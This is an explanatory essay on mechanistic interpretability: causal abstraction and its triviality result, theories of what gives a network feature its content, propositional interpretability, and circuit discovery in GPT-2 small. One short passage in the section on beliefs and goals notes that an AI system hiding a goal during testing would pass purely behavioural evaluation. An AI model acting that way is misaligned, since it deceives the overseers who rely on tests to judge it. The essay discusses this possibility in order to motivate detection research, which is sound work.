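- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text.
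- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, for each possible answer, some set of activations leads to it.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- **Success at the task.** The network gives the correct answer for every input.

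The theorem concerns interventions that replace a value with one the system would produce on another input, possibly after earlier replacements of the same kind.

The proof works because the recoding can carry out the algorithm itself. The activations at a layer identify the input, so a recoding can determine the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in one coordinate, with the remaining information in the others. When an experimenter changes the variable, the reverse recoding can map the altered coordinates to activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce every answer.

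This is a stronger triviality result than Putnam's. Chalmers showed that Putnam's mapping fails to capture what the rock would have done in other circumstances, while these recodings pass every test of that kind that the theorem covers. The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm already agree on every ordinary input, a limit that the slogan "any algorithm for any network" can hide. A network that recognises cats, for example, can't be mapped to an algorithm that plays chess. But the theorem does remove any difference between algorithms that give the same answers by different steps, and an interpreter wants to know those steps.

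Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such recodings in practice, using an existing method called distributed alignment search. The researcher first chooses which coordinates of the recoded layer will stand for a variable of the algorithm. The network then runs on two inputs, and the researcher copies the chosen coordinates from one run into the other. Training adjusts the recoding to make the network's answer after this swap match the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps on held-out data for which the two answers match.

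On the task of comparing two pairs, linear recodings worked worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. The decline disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the recoding, so it doesn't on its own show that the variables are harder to reach in the third layer. This more powerful recoding also scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

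In the language-model experiment, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but at every size the algorithm could be matched perfectly to a model with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps. With the most powerful recoding, the algorithm matched this model almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step, whereas with a linear recoding the match improved roughly in line with the model's own performance.

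This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network with random weights has not learned to track who gave what to whom, so the recoding must be supplying the algorithm. A high score from a powerful recoding is therefore no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. This objection applies less to the Texas experiment, because Lindsey and colleagues did not train their features to make the swap succeed, although they chose the groups by hand.

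The theorem also guarantees only that a recoding exists, not that training will find it. For the task of comparing two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and computes the answer from there in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of recoding. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their recoding network, since further tests suggested that the layers held the information.

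Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear recodings assume in advance that the network represents its variables linearly and will miss any that it does not, while those who permit any recoding will always find a match. Anyone choosing a middle course has to weigh a recoding's complexity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Researchers had already met this difficulty with probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, because a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the concept by itself. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear recodings where there is independent reason to think that the features are linear.

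### Prediction as a test of the recoding

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it refutes their definition. On their view, a causal explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different and how to control the system. A recoding that satisfies the condition does both, however odd it looks. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm. So they keep a permissive notion of implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

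A claim is explanatory, they argue, to the extent that it carries over to cases nobody has examined. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour. They often want to know what it will do after further training, and the task usually has no exact boundary. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we propose that she runs the two-comparison algorithm. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, whatever she used to record that two faces matched did not stand for sameness in general.

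This suggests requiring that a recoding fitted to some inputs keep working on new kinds of input, a restriction that does not assume linearity. Some evidence suggests the restriction is useful. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others that used only linear recodings to locate an algorithm's variables inside models. Knowing where the variables were helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the researchers could change the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

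Sutter and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. Their recodings worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in the training data, but scored low when the names were different. Someone who tested only familiar names would have wrongly concluded that the models had an algorithm for any two people. Testing a recoding on inputs unlike its training data is the best practical answer to the triviality result so far, though it depends on the experimenter choosing the right things to vary.

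Prediction does not settle the case of the two circuits, however. The recoding that turns one into the other is exact for all sixteen possible inputs, so no new input could make it fail. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the early-answer circuit does not really run the two-comparison algorithm. They attribute it to our expectation that a good explanation will cover, among other things, what a system will do as it learns and adapts.

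The intuition reflects how the circuits respond to faults. Suppose the part that stores P breaks and always holds 1. The two-comparison circuit now gives the wrong answer whenever the first pair differs, but the early-answer circuit is still always right because its output never depended on P. The translation can describe the early-answer circuit's fault only as two coordinated changes to the two-comparison circuit, in which P sticks at 1 and Q takes the value of the correct answer. So the translation preserves the result of every change, but not which changes are simple. If the effects of simple faults are part of what we mean by an algorithm, the circuits run different algorithms.

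Training adjusts a neural network's individual weights, and engineers remove individual neurons or attention heads. These changes are simple because of how the network is built, no matter who describes it. This is a reason to prefer recodings that stay close to the network's own variables, but it does not show that the right recodings are linear. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restriction on recodings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another.

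### The case for an explanation already in the network

The explanatory view goes further and holds that there is a correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, which they define as the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on some distribution of inputs, in terms of the structures the model learned. An interpreter's account is faithful to it to the extent that the account predicts the model's activations at each layer. Their example of success is an account of how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They note that other accounts predict the activations at each layer less well, and that substituting them for part of the model noticeably changes its performance.

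An interpreter has no direct access to the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a reason to think that an explanation that matches well is the ur-explanation. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Its proponents argue that successful scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. They conclude that the best theories are approximately true and that the things these theories describe, such as electrons, exist.

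Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument twice. First, a trained network makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen, which would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. So the network probably contains real representations and an explanation built from them. Second, if an interpreter's account of the network predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations, it would be a miracle if the account were far from the network's own explanation. They conclude that the network's own explanation, the ur-explanation, is well defined and unique.

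The second use of the argument gives a good reason to trust an account that predicts activations it was not fitted to. Matching every layer is much harder than matching the final answer, and most invented accounts would fail. But the argument does not rule out a second, equally successful account.

The early-answer circuit can be described in two ways. One account describes what it stores, P and R. The other describes it as running the two-comparison algorithm, with (P, Q) recoded as (P, R). Both accounts predict the two stored values exactly for every input, so they are equally faithful if faithfulness means matching activations.

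If a defender forbids recodings and insists on the network's own variables, the account that matches best is the full record of the network's arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard as a poor explanation. Preferring the shorter account would often help, but it may not help here, because the early-answer circuit's rule for R has to compare two pairs in one step, and a description of that rule is about as long as a description of the two comparisons. If we looked inside the part that computes R, we might even find a unit that stores Q, depending on how finely we looked.

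### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate three choices that arguments like Searle's tend to run together.

- **Labels** are the symbols that an observer attaches to physical states. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock-market prices. Relabelling it changes nothing about what the system would do, so no experiment can favour one label.
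- **The partition** covers what counts as part of the system, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider. Scientists choose a partition on theoretical grounds, but they can choose wrongly. A partition fails if it predicts effects that do not appear when someone intervenes.
- **The grain** is the level of detail at which the description distinguishes states. Once the partition, the interventions and a measure of quality are in place, the system's own behaviour determines which grain scores best.

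One such measure is effective information, which is how much knowing a system's current state reduces uncertainty about its next state when we set the system to each state equally often. Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. All four next states are then equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current state still leaves three possible next states in three cases out of four, so about 1.19 bits remain on average, and effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into one, the system has two states that each lead to themselves, and effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because of how the system behaves, regardless of what we call the states.

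Ma and Kanai use this separation to answer Searle. They agree that labels depend on an observer, since engineers decide by convention that a high voltage in a transistor means 1. But once engineers have set the threshold for "high", the device determines whether that voltage opens the next gate. Identifying a state by its effects differs from naming it, because a claim about effects can be false. This seems right, and it defeats the general claim that computation is only a matter of interpretation. A unit's label, such as "Texas", is a mixed case, because people choose the word but the predictions that come with it can be wrong.

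The answer is conditional, as Ma and Kanai say, because the best grain depends on a partition and a measure that scientists have to choose. Ma and Kanai reply that rival partitions lead to different predictions, so experiments can decide between them. That works for many rivals, but not for the two descriptions of the early-answer circuit, which divide the same four combined states into different pairs of variables. Each is correct about the interventions it describes. Effective information is also the same for both. If we set the four combined states equally often, two lead to an output of 1 and two to an output of 0, which gives 1 bit under either description.

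The causal structure of a network therefore determines whether a proposed algorithm passes, once researchers have stated the variables, the interventions and the permitted recodings. Two researchers who disagree about everything else should get the same result. Most proposed algorithms will fail under any reasonable restriction on recodings, which supports the explanatory view's claim that an account of a network can be wrong, and not merely unhelpful. But the causal structure does not determine which restriction to use, or which description to prefer when two translate exactly into each other. The pragmatic view is stronger here, since the reasons for choosing one description concern which faults, edits or new inputs someone needs to predict. A behaviour may also have more than one mechanism, since a network may contain several circuits that each reproduce it.

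For a finding such as the step through Texas, the claim that "the model runs this algorithm" is therefore incomplete. A reader also needs to know which recodings the researchers allowed and whether the match held on inputs unlike those used to find it. If the researchers trained the recoding, they should also report its score on an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much of the match the recoding can produce by itself.

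## What gives a feature its meaning

If Lindsey and colleagues had numbered their groups of features instead of naming them, they could still have reported that suppressing group 1 and switching on group 2 changes the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But they could not have said that the model finds the state and then its capital, because that account needs group 1 to stand for Texas. Causal abstraction tests whether values inside a network affect one another as an algorithm's variables do, but it doesn't determine what the values represent. In practice, researchers label a unit by what the inputs that activate it have in common. Philosophers who study mental representation have found several ways this method can fail.

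### The pattern and what it stands for

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, applies this distinction to neural networks, where "feature" can mean either one. Neurons and dictionary elements are competing candidates for the vehicle. The content of an image classifier's representation might be dogs, or only fluffy things.

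A label is an interpreter's attempt to state a feature's content. It can be wrong only if something other than the interpreter's choice of words determines that content. Williams and colleagues mention several candidates: the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it leads to, its relations to other vehicles, and the examples the network trained on. The right label for the same vehicle can differ depending on which of these determines its content.

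### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. She considers a network performing a task, which she defines as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

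- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property of some input wrong.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not offer them as a complete definition.

Many things carry information about something without representing it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that if information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would also represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture all at once, because its activity correlates with all three.

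The second criterion excludes information that the network does not use. A probe may decode a property from a layer even if no later layer uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a property is decodable from the claim that the model uses it, and notes that probing cannot establish the second. Harding's test is to remove the information from the activations and check whether the network performs worse.

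To explain the third criterion, Harding imagines that Google's language model BERT is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some activations represent parts of speech and wrongly represent "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can test it by changing those activations to encode "noun" and checking whether the model's answer improves. Harding thinks misrepresentation helps to explain a network's failures, just as its use of information helps to explain its successes.

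Some philosophers omit the third criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model, and they call a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the misrepresentation criterion is too strong. Its example is a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, so a mostly inaccurate representation can produce reliable success. This is a good objection to treating misrepresentation as a sure explanation of failure. But the example still relies on a standard by which the side streets are wrong, and for a neural network the hard part is saying where that standard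 comes from.

### A sameness network with one wrong input

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the task of comparing two pairs of objects. Suppose the second pair consists of two faces, each with one of ten expressions, so there are 100 possible pairs. A trained network has an internal value Q, which should be 1 when the expressions match and 0 otherwise. Q is correct for 99 pairs, but when a surprised face comes first and a frightened one second, Q is 1 and the network's final answer is wrong.

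Two rules could describe how the network sets Q. The simple rule is "1 if the expressions match". The exact rule is "1 if the expressions match, or if the first is surprised and the second frightened".

| First face | Second face | Q in the network | Simple rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | happy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| happy | sad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| surprised | frightened | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network misrepresents the surprised and frightened faces as having the same expression only if the simple rule gives the content of Q. If the exact rule does, then Q is 1 because its condition holds, and no internal value is mistaken. The final answer is still wrong for the task, because the network correctly computes something other than sameness.

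Under causal abstraction, the network implements the algorithm that contains the exact rule and only approximates the one with the simple rule. This holds for any number of errors, because we can add each one to the rule as another exception. So anyone who wants to say that a network makes internal mistakes must sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network slightly less well.

This is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that normally occurs when we see a dog but may also occur when we see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is not in error when the horse causes it.

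### What could make it a mistake

The standard may come from training. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue between John, who works on AI alignment, and Steve, a philosopher. They imagine a network with an activation vector for horses that also activates for a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlations would conclude that the vector means "horse, or cow at night", or that it is polysemantic. John points out that the vector may look polysemantic only because the network is sometimes wrong.

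To allow for error, Steve turns to teleosemantics, a family of theories that ground content in function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails, because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive. The thumping noise did not help them survive, so it is only a by-product. Similarly, a vector may have the function of indicating horses if training optimised it for that, even if it does so imperfectly. In the sameness example, training improved the network's answers by making Q track matching expressions. The exception for surprised and frightened faces did not improve the answers, so it is a by-product, and the simple rule gives the content of Q.

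This is the best reason for preferring the simple rule, because it does not depend on who is interpreting the network, but it has some awkward consequences. If the training data had labelled the surprised and frightened pair as a match, the exception would have improved the score, and Q would be correct by this standard. Steve doubts that a language model misrepresents anything by its own standard when it writes that the earth is flat, because it was trained to predict the next token and may be doing that well. Harding adds that developers train a model in stages with different objectives, and that people then give it tasks it was not optimised for. John calls the account one way to tackle the problem but does not commit to it.

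If function depends on history, the weights alone do not determine content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a person by chance. On the classical version of teleosemantics, the copy's internal states have no content, although it behaves just as the person would. Landau and Keren describe a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who agrees that the copy has no settled content at first but argues that it can acquire content as it learns from success and failure. Training would then be enough to give a neural network's states content, without biological evolution. But an interpreter who has only the finished weights would still lack some of the evidence for that content.

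The task can also set the standard for whether an activation is correct. In Harding's tests, the researcher states the task, and Q is wrong because a different value would have given a better answer. This standard is easy to apply, but the same activation could be correct for one task and wrong for another. *Representation in large language models* objects that a map of Toronto helps explain its owner's trips between any two points in the city, so what the map represents should not vary with the trip.

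Geiger and colleagues consider a third source, the system's own tendency to correct itself. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and adjusts, the simple rule describes an ideal it moves towards. A child who learns from correction and a network still in training both fit this description. A network with fixed weights does not, unless it is part of a larger system that checks its answers. A reader of the dialogue proposed a related standard, that an active horse neuron is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. This works best when a state influences many outputs. The Texas features might affect answers about cities, laws or rivers, and these could conflict, but Q affects only one answer.

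Finally, the interpreter may supply the standard. Geiger and colleagues suggest that routinely attributing simpler algorithms may improve our predictions in general. In the sameness example, the two rules agree about any new expression, so testing the network on unfamiliar faces would not distinguish them. But we would expect different results from further training under each rule, because training would probably remove an exception that improves nothing. If we prefer the simple rule for that reason, then Q counts as mistaken partly because we are interested in the network's future.

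### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content always depends on what people want to explain. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she defends a position between realism, which holds that mental representations have a determinate content regardless of such interests, and the view that they are at best useful fictions. She accepts that they are real causes of behaviour, but she calls attributing content to them a "pragmatically motivated gloss", justified by the purposes it serves. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she adds that the same kind of state might have had a different content or none, and that no special relation has to hold between a state and the thing it represents.

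*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues against her view but describes how it applies to brain research. A neural state varies with many things in the environment, and scientists pick the one that best suits what they want to communicate. They may say that a state in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, represents faces. The choice is not arbitrary, because the state must vary with faces to some degree. But many other descriptions would also meet that condition, and nothing in the brain selects one of them.

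Egan's view fits the way researchers talk. For the sameness network, it implies that neither rule is the true content of Q. Someone comparing the network with a child might call the odd input a mistake, while an engineer looking for the fault might prefer the exact rule.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, say that realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content fit together uneasily, and the Dallas example shows one reason for their concern. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand according to what they seemed to represent. If what the features represent depends on the researchers' interests, so do the boundaries of the group, and the vehicle is less independent of those interests than Egan needs it to be. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues instead that in some areas of cognitive science, content is part of the theory itself and has an explanatory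 role there.

### Reading the digit from the connections

An experiment from December 2025 suggests that a network's structure can narrow down content a great deal. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) asks whether someone could tell what a neuron represents from its connections alone. Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I | R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. Ambiguity is zero if only one interpretation is possible and about 3.3 bits if ten are equally likely.

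Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten output neurons, one per digit. Some had ordinary training and some had dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, here 20% of the hidden ones. Others stayed untrained as a control. The decoding then went as follows:

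1. Take the 50 weights that lead into each output neuron, and shuffle the ten neurons so that their order reveals nothing.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of neurons, which gives a ten-by-ten table.
3. Average the tables of five other networks whose neurons are in a known order, to make a reference.
4. Try all 3,628,800 orderings of the shuffled neurons, and keep the one whose table is closest to the reference.

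Across ten test networks of each kind, the method identified every output neuron in the dropout networks, 38% in the ordinary networks and 12% in the untrained ones. Guessing would give 10%. The dropout and ordinary networks classified digits about equally well, so good performance does not guarantee that a neuron's role can be identified from its connections. The method also worked when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes. With only two output neurons, it did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in either order.

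Lässig concludes that structure determines content, because the decoder finds a pattern already present in the networks rather than imposing a convention as a file format does. But the reference networks came with labelled neurons, so the decoder shows only that a neuron has the same place among its neighbours as one already known to stand for 3. Someone with the connections and no labelled network would learn which neurons resemble each other, but not that any of them concern digits.

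Lässig acknowledges that the measured ambiguity depends on knowing the context, but replies that the connections also reveal some of that context. A trained decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing. However, the decoder only had to choose between two known datasets, and every experiment used small networks trained on labelled images.

The result doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. If every network responds to a badly written 8 as if it were a 3, the connections will be the same whether we say the neuron means "3" or "3, or an 8 that looks like one". Landau and Keren make this point about the larger claim that AI models are converging on a single representation of reality, arguing that similar structure in two models does not explain why a state in either has one content instead of another. They also cite Gröger and others, who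 found that many reported similarities between models disappeared after they controlled for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. This concern applies less to Lässig's result, since the untrained networks scored close to chance.

### From tennis court to tennis ball

Most labels come from examples, usually the few inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but these can mislead. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the vision model DINOv3, then used an image generator to produce pictures that activate a chosen feature to different degrees. For one feature, pictures with low activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. As activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied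 more. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably label the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court.

Zhou and colleagues argue that picking the strongest examples is a biased way to sample what a feature responds to. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation on it. A cut-off discards every image below some value of s, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples. They propose to reweight all images instead:

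q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

A larger β gives more weight to strongly activating images. Suppose 90% of images have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2. A cut-off between 1 and 2 keeps only the last group. If β makes each extra unit of activation multiply an image's weight by ten, the three groups have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so about a third of the sample comes from each. An interpreter would then see examples of weak, moderate and strong activation.

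The tennis case is a single illustrative feature, and its pictures are generated. The generator affects what appears in them, since the explanations got worse when Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces. We can't infer from this case how many labels are wrong, but it shows why a label drawn from top examples should state its activation range, as in "tennis ball, at high activation", until someone has looked at the rest of the range.

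The feature might mean "tennis", with a court as weaker evidence for it than a ball. Or it might mean "tennis ball", in which case its weak activity on an empty court is a mistake, like the horse vector's response to a cow. The same pictures fit both descriptions. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know what later layers do with weak activation. If they use it to predict a ball, the second label is better supported. The cat and car neuron needs the same check, because a V shape shared by its images does not show whether later layers use the V.

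### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even correct labels for every feature would leave out information that matters for predicting what a system will do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts does not distinguish these propositions.

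The proposition is not enough either. A system that represents that a demographic group is often denied loans might believe this about current practice, or might have it as a goal. Philosophers call attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and intention, propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of these attitudes. Because people disagree about whether AI systems have minds, he allows generalised attitudes that do not require one. In this broad sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

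David Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives a sample log from a game of chess. It contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A complete log is impossible, since a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but a partial one could cover those that are active at a given time. Current tools do not get far even with these. Probes have recovered some propositions, such as which country a person in a text lives in, but only as something like beliefs. Sparse autoencoders find concepts, which could be used to build a log of attitudes.

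Chalmers places the project in the tradition of radical interpretation, which asks how we could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers follows Lewis but replaces the physical facts with computational ones, such as the network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs.

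Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers have put too much weight on internal facts. They consider methods that match feature directions or circuits to everyday categories, such as belief and desire, too fragile to give the results we need. They would ground interpretation in severe tests of how a system behaves across many realistic contexts, with mechanistic tools as one part of the work. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI systems, makes the compatible argument that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but that these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in new settings.

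Some evidence of this fragility comes from probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Williams and colleagues recount that researchers presented these probes as a way to extract a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the probes did not generalise well, and argued that a state is a belief only if it also drives suitable behaviour. Later researchers built better datasets and used interventions to check that the states affected the model's outputs.

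Goals strengthen the case for behaviour, because a belief and a goal can have the same content. Suppose a chess program has an internal state that represents the queen on f8 when the queen is elsewhere. If the state is a belief, it is false, and a properly working system will revise it after checking the board. If it is a goal, the system will try to move the queen to f8. We can't tell which it is from the content alone, so we have to find out how the system responds to the mismatch.

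Behaviour cannot be the only evidence, however, because a system that hides a goal during testing would pass a purely behavioural test. Williams and colleagues note that one major hope for mechanistic interpretability is to detect unsafe processing that behaviour does not reveal. Researchers could use behaviour to establish what a state does in cases where they can check the result, and then look for the same state in cases where they cannot. For the chess log, they could lower the program's credence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and see whether it chooses another move. If the program keeps moving the queen to f8 in positions where that loses, the log lists the wrong goal, however well its labels match the activations.

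## How a circuit is found and tested

Researchers have to find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour before they can say what a part represents or which algorithm a group of parts carries out. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the procedure that researchers had settled on. Researchers chose a behaviour, collected prompts that bring it out, and picked a metric to measure it. They decided how finely to divide the network, then replaced internal values in repeated experiments to discard as many parts as possible without losing the behaviour. The remaining parts were the circuit, and the researchers still had to work out what each one did.

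### Two names in a sentence

The most studied language-model circuit is in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

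A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong name. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" split GPT-2 small's attention layers into their 144 heads and treated each head separately at each token position. It left the blocks of neurons intact. When every neuron block after the first was knocked out, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore explains only the heads, and it depends on the neurons still running.

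When a head is removed, its output has to be replaced with something, because later layers take it as input. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since those layers may depend on the head's usual average value. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the head's activation with its average over a set of sentences. Their sentences had the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so neither of the first two names is the obvious answer. The average removes information about which name appears where and which one repeats, but keeps the information that a name comes next.

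### Working back from the answer

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started at the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's contribution with its value from a three-name sentence, but only along the direct route from that head to the output. For three heads in the last layers, this caused a large drop in the logit difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and continued back towards the input.

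At each stage, the researchers also studied what the heads they had found did. The three late heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed many names through each head's weights. The same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Four earlier heads influenced where the name movers attend, and replacing their contribution made the name movers attend more to "John". The researchers called these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

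The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by using the previous token heads |
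| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when they knocked out all the name movers at once to check for missing copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They added to the circuit the eight heads with the most direct influence after the knockout. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy the subject. The term "backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do after the knockout, not a role they share in normal operation. The researchers suspect that training with dropout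 taught the model to compensate.

The patching experiments gave Wang and colleagues a subset of heads and a measure of how strongly each affected the others. The researchers themselves supplied the labels for the groups of heads and the algorithm that the circuit is supposed to carry out: find the names in the sentence, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They had chosen the task partly because it had a simple solution. The evidence for the labels is uneven, because they tested the name movers thoroughly but omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not establish how the induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name.

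Wang and colleagues also tested the account as a whole by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, so that both names repeat. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. But an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output when both repeat, and the model still chose correctly about three times out of four. They acknowledged that they did not fully understand how the model handles these sentences.

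### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections. They represented the network as a graph in which each attention head and block of neurons is a node. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, every node receives input from all earlier ones, and each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

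The ACDC algorithm starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. It removes one edge at a time by replacing the value that passes along it with the value from a contrasting prompt, then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out, and otherwise it restores it. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a date range such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method is greedy because it never reconsiders an edge it has removed, and in one experiment the order in which it tested edges changed the result. It is also slow on large models because it tests every edge separately.

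A faster approach estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in an activation. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the contrasting activation and the normal one. This fails where the output has stopped changing with the activation. Suppose an activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the output equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

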